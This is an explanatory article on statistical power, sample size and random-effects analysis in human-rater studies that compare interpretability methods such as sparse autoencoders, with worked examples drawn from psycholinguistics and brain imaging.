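# Statistical power and sample size when comparing interpretability methods with human raters

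## What is compared, and what statistical power means

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms that people can understand. Much of it splits the network's internal activity into parts, called features, and asks what each one responds to. There are several competing methods for doing this, and a common way to choose between them is to show people some features from each and measure how much sense the features make. Statistical power is the chance that such a study detects a difference of a given size between two methods, if that difference exists. It depends on how many features and people the study includes, and on how much each of them varies.

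### Features, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called the layer's activations. An image model does the same for a picture. The simplest part of this list that might be meaningful is a single position, called a neuron or, in some image networks, a channel. The usual objection to treating neurons as meaningful parts is that many respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

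A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a different set of parts. It is a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from the large one. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write its task as approximating a list of activations $x$ by a sum:

$$x \approx x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x_0$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and the non-negative number $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly direction $i$ is present. There are far more directions than there are numbers in $x$. In the basic design, training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the $f_i(x)$, and the second penalty pushes most of the $f_i(x)$ to zero. The SAE therefore rewrites each input as a sum of a few directions. Each direction is called a feature, $f_i(x)$ is that feature's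 activation, and all the features from one training run form a dictionary. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained SAEs on six image models. Their dictionaries held 3,840 or 7,680 features, of which only 38 could be active for any one image patch.

This training doesn't reward directions for being meaningful, so a direction can help the reconstruction and still make no sense to a person. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call any learned direction a "feature", interpretable or not. SAE designs differ in how they keep the activations sparse. Developers can compare designs on reconstruction error and the number of active features without human raters, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues regard those measures as imperfect proxies for quality, so they added a study with human raters.

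Raters judge coherence, meaning whether the inputs that activate a feature share something a person can see. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning well enough to tell activating examples from others, even if they cannot put it into words. They treat human judgement as the gold standard and accept a language model's ratings only so far as these track people's. Language models now do much of the rating. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, two of them scored the coherence of 25 features per design. People still check automatic scores, as in *From Input to Output* (2026), where two researchers rated 40 features to see whether such a score matched their ratings.

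Studies may compare ways of extracting features, ways of explaining them to people, or whole models. Some differences are large. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers gave random neurons an average of 32.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, and random SAE features 52.8. Differences between SAE designs are harder to detect. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters judged features from three designs, and the designs were rated similarly interpretable. The designs may be about equally good, or the study may have been too small to distinguish them. A reader can't tell which without knowing how large a difference the study would have detected.

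### Three ways to ask

In the **intruder test**, a rater tries to pick the one example that doesn't belong with the others. For a feature that responds to ways of crossing a river, the rater might read five short passages, each with a word highlighted. Four have "bridge", "ferry", "ford" and "causeway" highlighted, and the intruder is a passage about baking with "oven" highlighted. If the feature responds to unrelated things, the other four passages have nothing in common and the rater can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly is one divided by the number of examples, so 20% with five. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used four examples to compare four methods, so chance was 25%.

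Paulo and Belrose ran the five-example version on 56 SAE features and served as the raters themselves. They took each intruder from passages that activate other features, and highlighted random words in it so the highlighting would not give it away. Their accuracy averaged 65%, and 78% when the examples came from the feature's strongest activations. The intruder is harder to spot when the examples activate the feature weakly, so for a fair comparison, both methods' examples have to come from the same part of the activation range.

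*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gave crowdworkers a **two-way forced choice**. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a feature, and the other shows nine that activate it least. Two new images appear in the middle. If the first nine all contain feathers and the other nine do not, the rater should pick the new image with feathers. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. With natural images as the references, raters chose correctly around 80% of the time for all nine models in the study. Those trials used the most extreme new images available, and accuracy dropped sharply when the study tried slightly less extreme ones for two of the models.

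Raters can score above the 50% expected from guessing without knowing what the feature is about. Colin and colleagues give the example of a trial in which the weakly activating images make it obvious that the feature is *not* about corn, so a rater can answer correctly by elimination. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information. Raters should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model (ResNet-50) and 53.6% on another (ViT-B/32). In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had beaten ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80%, but the order reverses when each score is measured from its new baseline. More raters would not have fixed this, because a larger sample makes a biased score more precise without removing the bias.

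With a **rating scale**, the rater gives an opinion. In the study by Sun and colleagues, raters saw the three passages that activated a concept most strongly, together with a short summary, and rated how easy the concept was to understand, from 1 to 5. Three passages that all complain about slow service might get a 5, and three with no visible link might get a 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a coarser scale of "No", "Maybe" and "Yes", scored as 0, 1 and 2.

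A rating has no right answer and no chance level, and people use the same scale differently. It may also measure how well people feel they understand something more than how well they actually do. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features in words and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Of the six models, people were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they did worst on them when they had to click on the place in a new image where the feature would be active.

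### Standard error, significance and power

An imagined study uses the intruder test to compare two SAEs, A and B, trained on the same language model. If every possible rater judged every feature in both SAEs, accuracy would be 82.5% for A and 77.5% for B, so the true difference is 5 percentage points. A real study can use only some of the features and some of the raters, so its estimate lands somewhere around 5 points.

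If the researchers repeated the study with new features and new raters, they would get a different estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over many such repeats, but it can be calculated from one study. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for tests of language models, and they also apply here. For $n$ independent responses, each right or wrong, with a share $p$ correct, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 250 responses at 80% correct, this is 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two separate averages is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, so with 250 responses for each SAE it is 3.6 percentage points.

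A difference is statistically significant at the two-sided 5% level if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. If A and B were equally good, chance would produce such a result in 5% of studies. With a standard error of 3.6 points, the estimate must exceed about 7 points to be significant. The true difference is 5 points, so most studies of this size will not find a significant difference.

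Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when a true difference of a stated size exists. Here it is 29%, and the table lists the power for other standard errors.

| Standard error of the difference | True difference of 5 points, in standard errors | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 points | 1.0 | 17% |
| 3.6 points | 1.4 | 29% |
| 2.5 points | 2.0 | 52% |
| 1.8 points | 2.8 | 80% |
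| 1.5 points | 3.3 | 92% |

Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, which means missing a real difference one time in five. The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the minimum detectable difference. J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, defines this as the smallest true effect that would produce a significant estimate with the chosen probability.

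A study has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.8 times the standard error, which is where the 2.8 in the table comes from. Estimates scatter around the true difference in a bell curve whose standard deviation is the standard error. For 80% of that curve to lie beyond 1.96 standard errors, its centre must be another 0.84 standard errors out, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. For two groups of sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for single observations, the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the minimum detectable difference as $2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{1/N_1 + 1/N_2}$. A right-or-wrong response at 80% accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.4, so with 1,000 responses for each SAE the formula gives 0.05, or 5 points. Going from 29% power to 80% requires halving the standard error, which takes four times as many responses because the standard error shrinks with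 the square root of their number.

MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that the minimum detectable difference describes the true difference and is not a threshold for the *observed* one. In the study with 1,000 responses for each SAE, the minimum detectable difference is 5 points, but any estimate above 3.5 points is significant. Estimates also vary widely at 80% power. If the true difference is 5 points, 95% of such studies would estimate it at between 1.5 and 8.5 points.

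### The assumed values

The figure of 1,000 holds only if every response comes from a new rater looking at a new feature, but real studies reuse both. Zimmermann and colleagues had 30 people judge each feature, and each person did 40 trials. Responses that share a feature or a rater tend to be right or wrong together, so the standard error depends on where the variation comes from. The imagined study therefore needs four more numbers, all standard deviations on a scale where 1 is 100% accuracy.

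| Source of variation | Standard deviation | What it means for the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Between features of one SAE | 0.12 | On a fairly clear feature, raters find the intruder about 92% of the time; on a fairly murky one, about 68% |
| Between raters | 0.05 | Over the same features, a fairly good rater scores 85% and a fairly weak one 75% |
| Rater-by-method | 0.02 | Raters differ in how much better they do on A than on B |
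| Single responses | 0.38 | Even for a known rater and a known feature, the next response is hard to predict |

The rater-by-method value is on the scale of half the difference between methods. Each rater's accuracy can be written as their personal average plus half their personal gap on A's features, and as that average minus half the gap on B's. The half-gap averages 2.5 points across raters, with a standard deviation of 2, so the full gap averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 4. About two thirds of raters have a true gap between 1 and 9 points, and roughly one in ten would do better on B however many trials they did.

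The value for single responses follows from the other three. A response that is right 80% of the time has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Features account for 0.0144 of this, raters for 0.0025 and the rater-by-method term for 0.0004. That leaves 0.1427, whose square root is 0.38. About nine tenths of the variance in one response is therefore chance variation in the individual trial. Miller splits the variance for test questions in the same way, and notes that repeated answers to a question reduce only the error from chance variation, while reducing the error from differences between questions (here, between features) requires more questions.

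All four values and the accuracy of 80% are assumptions, not measurements from a particular study, though 80% is near the 78% that Paulo and Belrose scored on strongly activating examples. The standard deviation of 0.12 is only an approximation, because two standard deviations above 80% would be 104%. Real features must therefore cluster below 100%, with a longer tail of low scores. The 0.12 may also be too small for some dictionaries. Over the whole range of activations, a third of Paulo and Belrose's features scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%, a much wider spread than 0.12 would produce, even with only 10 to 20 trials per feature.

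## Why features must be treated as a sample: the language-as-fixed-effect problem

In the imagined study, features within one SAE vary with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the researchers show raters only ten features from each SAE, one SAE may get the clearer ten by luck, and most raters will then do better on it. Recruiting more raters doesn't fix this, because they all see the same twenty features. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, faced this problem in the 1960s with words instead of features, and worked out much of the statistics needed to compare SAEs.

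### Coleman's nouns and verbs

The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman illustrated the problem in 1964 with a thought experiment, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells. An experimenter believes that some measurement, such as the time people take over a task, is higher for nouns than for verbs. The experimenter tests a group of people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. A rival who believes the opposite tests other people on other nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference the other way. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but each reported a finding about one list of words as a fact about nouns and verbs in general.

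Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine two titles for a brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and in the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. A standard analysis supports only the first title, though nearly every researcher would prefer the second. The interpretability equivalent of the first would be "Raters find the intruder more often for these ten features of SAE A than for those ten features of SAE B". Few people would want to read a paper with such a narrow result. Coleman thought that many language studies had "little scientific point" if their conclusions applied only to the words in the experiment.

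Herbert Clark (1973) gave the mistake its usual name in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A factor is a fixed effect if the conclusion is only about the levels tested, and a random effect if those levels are a sample from a larger population. The fallacy is to analyze the words as a fixed effect and then draw a conclusion about the whole language.

When researchers compare two SAEs, the method is a fixed effect because they chose those two SAEs to compare them. The raters and the features are random effects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction for tests of language models. It treats test items and prompt wordings as random because others might have been drawn, and models as fixed because evaluators usually choose them on purpose.

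Ten features from a dictionary of 3,840 are a sample, even though the dictionary is finite. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, argue that language materials have to be a sample because nobody could list every possible word and sentence. A computer can list every feature in the dictionary, which makes it easy to draw them at random, but allowing for the dictionary's finite size would reduce the error from sampling ten of them by only about 0.1%.

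### Two tests, and why passing both is not enough

Before Clark, the standard analysis averaged over the words and tested the averages across participants. This is the by-participant test, and psychologists write its statistic as $F_1$. The by-item test, $F_2$, averages over the participants and tests the averages across words.

*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* calculates $F_1$ and $F_2$ for a data set with 1,020 participants and 420 words, in which each word followed a related or unrelated prime. For $F_1$, the analyst calculates each participant's average response time for each type of prime, then compares the 1,020 pairs of averages. The overall averages were 660.0 and 674.9 milliseconds, and $F_1$ was 766.1. For $F_2$, the analyst does the same for each of the 420 words. The overall averages were 661.4 and 677.6 milliseconds, and $F_2$ was 649.3.

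With two conditions, $F$ is the difference divided by its standard error, squared, so the threshold of 1.96 standard errors becomes an $F$ of 3.84. The numbers in brackets in an expression such as $F_1(1,19)$ are the degrees of freedom. The 1 means that there are two conditions, and the 19 means that there were 20 participants. The threshold rises as the second number falls, so it is somewhat higher than 3.84 in small samples.

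A significant $F_1$ is evidence that the difference would persist with new participants and the same words, and a significant $F_2$ is evidence that it would persist with new words and the same participants. Researchers want to know whether it would persist with both new participants and new words, which involves both kinds of sampling error. A difference can be large enough to detect against either error alone but too small to detect against the two combined.

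Clark's solution was a statistic called $F'$, which approximates the right ratio, and a simpler one that gives the lowest value $F'$ could have:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

This formula is easier to understand in terms of standard errors. If $d$ is the observed difference, $SE_1$ its standard error in the by-participant test and $SE_2$ its standard error in the by-item test, then $F_1 = d^2/SE_1^2$ and $F_2 = d^2/SE_2^2$. Putting these into Clark's formula gives

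$$\min F' = \frac{d^2}{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

So min F′ compares the difference with both errors added together. Its first degree of freedom is 1 for two conditions, and the other is

$$\frac{(F_1 + F_2)^2}{F_1^2/n_2 + F_2^2/n_1}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the last numbers in the brackets of $F_1$ and $F_2$.

Suppose that 20 people respond to 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and that they take 40 milliseconds longer on the nouns. The by-participant test gives $F_1(1,19) = 8$, so the standard error of the difference is 14.1 milliseconds. The by-item test gives $F_2(1,38) = 5$, so its standard error is 17.9 milliseconds. The combined standard error is $\sqrt{14.1^2 + 17.9^2} = 22.8$ milliseconds, and the 40-millisecond difference is only 1.75 times that. In Clark's form, min F′ is (8 × 5)/(8 + 5), or 3.08, with (8 + 5)²/(8²/38 + 5²/19), or 56, denominator degrees of freedom.

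| Test | Value | Threshold at the 5% level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F_1(1,19)$ | 8.00 | 4.38 | 0.011 |
| $F_2(1,38)$ | 5.00 | 4.10 | 0.031 |
| $\min F'(1,56)$ | 3.08 | 4.01 | 0.085 |

Both separate tests are significant, but the combined test is not. Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides give a real and nearly as clear example from an experiment on whether reading a sentence changes people's later judgements of grammar. One effect was significant by participants and marginally significant by items, but the min F′ test gave a p-value of 0.195.

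Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure each test's error rate. In extreme cases, $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone produced false positives at ten times the intended rate or more, which for a test at the 5% level means at least half of all experiments with no real effect. Requiring both to be significant did not keep the rate down to its intended level.

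They also found that both of Clark's statistics were very conservative when the items differed little or when participants all responded to the treatment in much the same way, so the tests missed real differences too often. For min F′, this happens because chance variation in single responses contributes to both $SE_1$ and $SE_2$, so adding them counts it twice. If the items are all alike and so are the participants' reactions, there is no other variation, and min F′ is half what it should be.

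This reputation for being conservative discouraged researchers from relying on min F′. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) recount in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that the *Journal of Memory and Language* for a time expected authors to report min F′ but never required it to be significant. Researchers kept treating a result as general if $F_1$ and $F_2$ were each significant. Barr and colleagues' simulations confirmed that this rule gives more false positives the more the effect varies across participants and items.

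### Ten features and fifty raters

The same arithmetic applies to the imagined study. Suppose now that SAEs A and B both have a true accuracy of 80%. The researchers draw ten features from each, and 50 raters each judge all twenty features once. For each rater, the researchers subtract the accuracy on B's features from the accuracy on A's, and they test whether the average of the 50 differences is zero. This is a by-rater test, the equivalent of $F_1$.

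The differences vary from rater to rater for two reasons. Raters' true gaps between A and B have a standard deviation of 4 points, which is a variance of 0.0016. Chance variation in single responses adds 0.1427/10 for each SAE, or 0.0285 for both. The standard error that the researchers calculate is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0016 + 0.0285}{50}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the luck of the draw. The average of ten features has a variance of 0.0144/10 from the choice of features, and there are two such averages, so the actual standard error is

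$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0016 + 0.0285}{50} + \frac{2 \times 0.0144}{10}} = 0.059$$

or 5.9 points. The researchers will declare any difference above 1.96 × 2.5, or about 4.8 points, significant. But 4.8 points is only 0.82 of the actual standard error, and a normally distributed estimate falls further than that from zero 41% of the time. About two studies in five would report that one of two equal SAEs is better.

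Adding raters makes this worse:

| Raters | Standard error in the by-rater test | Actual standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.5 points | 6.4 points | 29% |
| 50 | 2.5 points | 5.9 points | 41% |
| 100 | 1.7 points | 5.6 points | 55% |
| 200 | 1.2 points | 5.5 points | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 5.4 points | 84% |

Adding raters hardly changes the actual standard error, because most of it comes from the choice of features. The calculated standard error, however, keeps shrinking towards zero. Any two sets of ten features will differ at least slightly in average clarity, and with enough raters the test will detect that difference. The difference is real for these particular features, but it isn't evidence about the two SAEs.

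The ratio of the actual standard error to the calculated one, for $R$ raters and $q$ features from each SAE, is

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{0.0144\,R}{0.1427 + 0.0008\,q}}$$

where 0.0008 is twice the rater-by-method variance. With 50 raters and ten features the ratio is 2.4. Westfall and colleagues give an approximate formula that behaves the same way, and their simulated brain-imaging experiments show the pattern. They divided each estimated effect by its uncertainty, with and without allowing for differences between stimuli. When stimuli varied moderately, allowing for them reduced the result by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

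The formula depends only weakly on $q$. If all 50 raters judged 100 features from each SAE, the by-rater test would still give false positives 34% of the time. Extra features reduce the actual standard error, but they also add responses, which reduces the calculated one almost as fast. They are still worth having, because the actual standard error falls from 5.9 points to 1.9, which makes the false differences much smaller. But an analysis that treats features as fixed would still often call those differences significant.

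A by-feature test, the equivalent of $F_2$, does much better here. The researchers average each feature's accuracy over the 50 raters and compare A's ten averages with B's ten. Their standard error then includes the differences between features and omits only the rater-by-method variance, which is tiny when divided by 50 raters. With few raters, this omission matters more. If five raters judged 100 features from each SAE, the by-feature test would give false positives about 9% of the time, because the researchers would mistake those five people happening to find A's features easier for a property of A.

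### From two tests to one model

Social psychologists have made the same mistake as psycholinguists. In their studies, participants often respond to photographs of people from two ethnic groups, and the researchers average over the photographs and draw conclusions about the groups. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) describe the problem as pervasive and largely ignored, despite warnings going back to Clark. They show that leaving out either participants or stimuli as a source of variation substantially biases the analysis, and they reanalyse several well-known data sets with both included. In a later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), they extend the argument to psychotherapy trials, where a few therapists treat many patients. They think this error probably explains many failed replications in psychology.

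Brain imaging studies had the same problem. Westfall and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen experiments and judged that 63 used several stimuli and clearly needed to generalise beyond them. They knew of no primary study in the field that had treated both participants and stimuli as random. They also reanalysed existing data sets and found that, in most of them, ignoring the differences between stimuli had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%.

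All these fields now address the problem with a mixed model, which contains both fixed and random effects. It is fitted to individual responses instead of averages and estimates all the sources of variation at once. Clark had to combine two separate tests because nothing better was available with the methods and computers of the time. Baayen and colleagues introduced psycholinguists to the version with crossed random effects, in which the same items can appear for every participant.

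They explain it with a small invented data set of three people responding to three words, with either a short or a long delay between a prime and the word. In one trial, a person responded to a word after the short delay in 475 milliseconds. The model builds this number up from parts:

| Part | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Average response after the long delay | 522.2 |
| Effect of the short delay | −19.0 |
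| This word is easier than average | −28.3 |
| This person is faster than average | −26.2 |
| The short delay helps this person less than most | +11.0 |
| Chance variation in this trial | +15.4 |

The first two parts are fixed effects, and they would stay the same in a new experiment. The other four would be different with new people, words and trials, so the model estimates how widely each of them varies and uses those variances to work out the uncertainty in the −19.0. For the imagined study, the word becomes a feature, the person becomes a rater, and the effect of the delay becomes the difference between the SAEs. The four standard deviations that the study assumes are the spreads of the last four parts. (The arithmetic is easiest to see with response times. Right-or-wrong answers need a variant of the model.)

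Analyzing single responses rather than averages also avoids exaggerating effect sizes. Averages vary less than the responses they summarize, so the same difference looks larger when expressed in standard deviations of the averages. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial that uses ratings of faces, warns that by-participant and by-stimulus analyses exaggerate effect sizes for this reason. A researcher who used such an effect size from an earlier study to plan an analysis of single responses would recruit too few raters.

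### When the by-rater test is good enough

Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, disputed Clark's conclusion. They agreed that requiring both $F_1$ and $F_2$ gives too many false positives, but argued that the right analysis depends on the design of the experiment. As Schuurman summarises their position, $F_1$ is biased if experimenters draw the items for each condition randomly and independently. But experimenters often match the items, so that each noun has a verb of similar length and frequency, or counterbalance them, so that each item appears in one condition for half the participants and in the other condition for the rest. If they do this carefully, the items in the two conditions differ little by chance, and $F_1$ is enough on its own.

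The argument is correct but limited, and it applies to some interpretability studies. Suppose the two methods explain the same twenty features to people, one with a written description and the other with a set of example images. Half of the 50 raters see ten of the features with descriptions and the other ten with images, and the other half see the reverse. An unclear feature then lowers both methods' scores equally, so its effect cancels out of the comparison.

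But features may also differ in how much better one explanation works than the other. A texture, for example, may be easy to show but hard to describe. If the standard deviation of this gap across features is 4 points, the same as across raters in the imagined study, a by-rater test that accounts for which version each rater saw would give false positives 7% of the time, which many researchers would tolerate. If the standard deviation is 12 points, the rate is 19% with 50 raters and back up to 41% with 200. Counterbalancing therefore makes the by-rater test adequate only if the gap is nearly the same for all features, and a study has to check that before relying on the test.

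Two SAEs usually have different features, so the researchers can't counterbalance by showing every feature under both A and B. They could instead match features, for example by pairing each of A's features with one of B's that is active equally often. Matching helps only to the extent that the matched property predicts coherence. If the property accounts for half of the variance between features, the false positive rate in the original study with 50 raters falls from 41% to 29%. If it accounts for nine tenths, the rate falls to 11%, but a property that predicted coherence that well could nearly replace the raters.

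Matching can also remove the difference the study is meant to detect. Suppose A is better because it has fewer rare features, which tend to be hard to interpret. If the researchers match features on how often they are active, they compare A's rare features with B's rare ones and A's common features with B's common ones, and A's advantage disappears. In *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a 2012 post on the blog Psychological Statistics, Baguley argues more generally, against Raaijmakers and colleagues, that a design that restricts which stimuli are used also restricts the population the result applies to.

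Baguley is more favourable to a design Clark suggested, in which every participant gets a different random set of items. Differences between items then show up as differences between participants, so the ordinary by-participant test includes them. Psycholinguists often can't use this design because too few words meet all their conditions. A dictionary with thousands of features is large enough for a computer to draw a new random set for each rater.

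## Deciding what the result should generalise to, and who rates what

Researchers draw each rater's random set of features from a list, and the choice of list determines which features the result applies to. The raters are also a sample from a larger group, and each dictionary is one of many that the same training method could have produced. Researchers need to decide what population each sample represents before they can work out how large it should be.

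### Which features

The simplest list contains every live feature in the dictionary, meaning those active on at least some inputs. A random draw from it can support the claim that a typical feature of SAE A is clearer than a typical feature of SAE B. Raters can't judge dead features because they have no activating examples. In the six dictionaries of Colin and colleagues, at most 2.5% of features were dead, so leaving them out hardly matters. But if half of one method's dictionary is dead, researchers should report that beside the coherence score, because a score based only on live features doesn't reflect it.

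A typical feature may be one that is hardly ever active. Suppose that in two other SAEs, C and D, 70% of the features are rare and together supply only 10% of all activations:

| | Accuracy on rare features | Accuracy on common features | Average over features | Average over activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE C | 70% | 95% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| SAE D | 78% | 85% | 80.1% | 84.3% |

D does better if every feature counts equally, and C does better if features are weighted by how often they are active. The average over features is the right measure for someone who wants to catalogue everything in the model. The average over activations is the right measure for someone who wants to read off what the model is doing on ordinary inputs, because they will mostly meet common features.

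Colin and colleagues took one image from each of 559 broad classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each image. Their result therefore applies to the features behind the model's decisions on such photographs, and it might not hold for another task. The same feature can rank in the top three for several images, so the 1,677 selections for each model contained fewer distinct features, from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. When the analysis treats features as a sample, the sample size is the number of distinct features.

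The list also has to specify layers. Colin and colleagues used only the final representation of each model, while Zimmermann and colleagues drew features from several layers. A study supports a claim about the whole model if it covers every layer, but only about a single layer if that is all it covers. A study that picks three layers out of 26 has sampled layers as well as features.

Researchers can treat features as fixed in two cases. The first is when raters judge the whole dictionary, because the choice of features then adds no error. Rating half of a dictionary removes half of the variance that comes from this choice. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE that works on whole sentences and has only 15 features, which a few raters could judge in an afternoon. The second case is when the claim is only about the features in the study. For example,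 an engineer who monitors a model through twelve particular features may only want to know whether people understand those twelve better from descriptions or from example images.

### One dictionary is one training run

SAE training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If researchers train only one dictionary per method, they can't separate the effect of the method from chance variation between training runs, even if every feature is rated.

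The features an SAE learns vary a lot between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed and paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in another. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

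In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found more agreement between runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. Longer training reduced this last share, which levelled off at about 8%.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter threshold of 0.9 and much shorter training, and reported an overlap between seeds of only 20%, which was still rising with more training. Two runs that started from the same weights but saw the data in a different order overlapped by only 30%. Small dictionaries are more stable. The SAE with 15 features had an average match rate of 93% over five seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng,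 Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found that about 70% of the features in SAEs of around 4,000 had a match in every one of five larger SAEs. When they changed the training data, pairs of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their features.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the problem is solvable and that suitable designs already reach a consistency of 0.80. That number is the average similarity of matched pairs, not a share of features. The average would also be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.40. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active on the same input, or perpendicular directions and always be active together.

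For a study with human raters, the match rate is less important than whether a new run would have a different average coherence, because two dictionaries could have no features in common and still be equally coherent on average. Colin and colleagues come closest to testing this with human data. They trained a second SAE on each of their six models and counted a feature as stable if its similarity to some feature in the second SAE exceeded 0.5, a lenient threshold. They recalculated each model's score using only the stable features. The score measures how well raters located a feature in a new image, and chance is 50.

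| Model | Stable features | Median score, all features | Median score, stable features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 64.6% | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B | 80.4% | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| CLIP | 50.1% | 79.7 | 76.4 |
| SigLIP | 76.6% | 71.4 | 74.3 |
| DINOv2 | 83.7% | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| DINOv3 | 50.7% | 79.6 | 79.1 |

No score moved by more than 3.3 points, and only CLIP and DINOv3, which had been 0.1 points apart, swapped ranks. This is mostly reassuring, but CLIP's lead over SigLIP shrank from 8.3 points to 2.1, so that gap came largely from features that another run might not have produced. Nobody rated the second set of dictionaries, so we can't tell from the table how much a model's score would vary between runs.

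In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) did measure variation between runs, but with automated scores. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and scored every SAE at several points during training. One of the scores tests whether a language model can use another model's description of a feature to predict when the feature is active. The choice of variant accounted for 16% of the variation in this score, the seed for 11%, and changes within a single run for 72%. The standard deviation between seeds was about four fifths of that between variants, and one seed produced a different winner from the other two. Three seeds give only rough estimates. The four variants were also very similar, and the seed would matter less in a comparison of very different designs.

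Training several dictionaries per method reduces the error caused by variation between training runs. Suppose that average coherence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one dictionary per method, this variation alone gives the difference between methods a standard error of 2.8 points, however many features and raters the study has. With four dictionaries per method, it falls to 1.4. The raters do no extra work, because the researchers can take 25 features from each of four dictionaries instead of 100 from one. The researchers can also estimate how much the runs differ, which they can't do with one dictionary per method.

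The runs have to be independent. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one type of SAE to the runs' shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.

One dictionary per method is enough if people will use those particular dictionaries. Someone choosing between two published SAEs doesn't need to know what another training run would have produced. The imagined study makes this kind of comparison, so it can show that SAE A is clearer than SAE B, but not that A's training method is better.

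### Whom the raters stand for

Crowd workers are the easiest raters to treat as a sample, because researchers can always recruit more from the same pool. But that pool is narrower than the general population. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 native English speakers through Prolific, and analysed the 377 who passed the practice trials, answered every attention check correctly and took a normal amount of time. Their results therefore apply to attentive native English speakers on Prolific. Judd and colleagues point out that more uniform participants give a study more power but limit who its results can generalise to.

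Authors sometimes do the rating themselves, as Paulo and Belrose did in their intruder study. It's hard to say what population two authors are a random sample of, so the safest conclusion is only that these two people found one method clearer. Authors also hope for a particular result, so the software should hide which method each feature came from. A test with right answers is also safer than a rating scale, where their hopes can directly affect the score.

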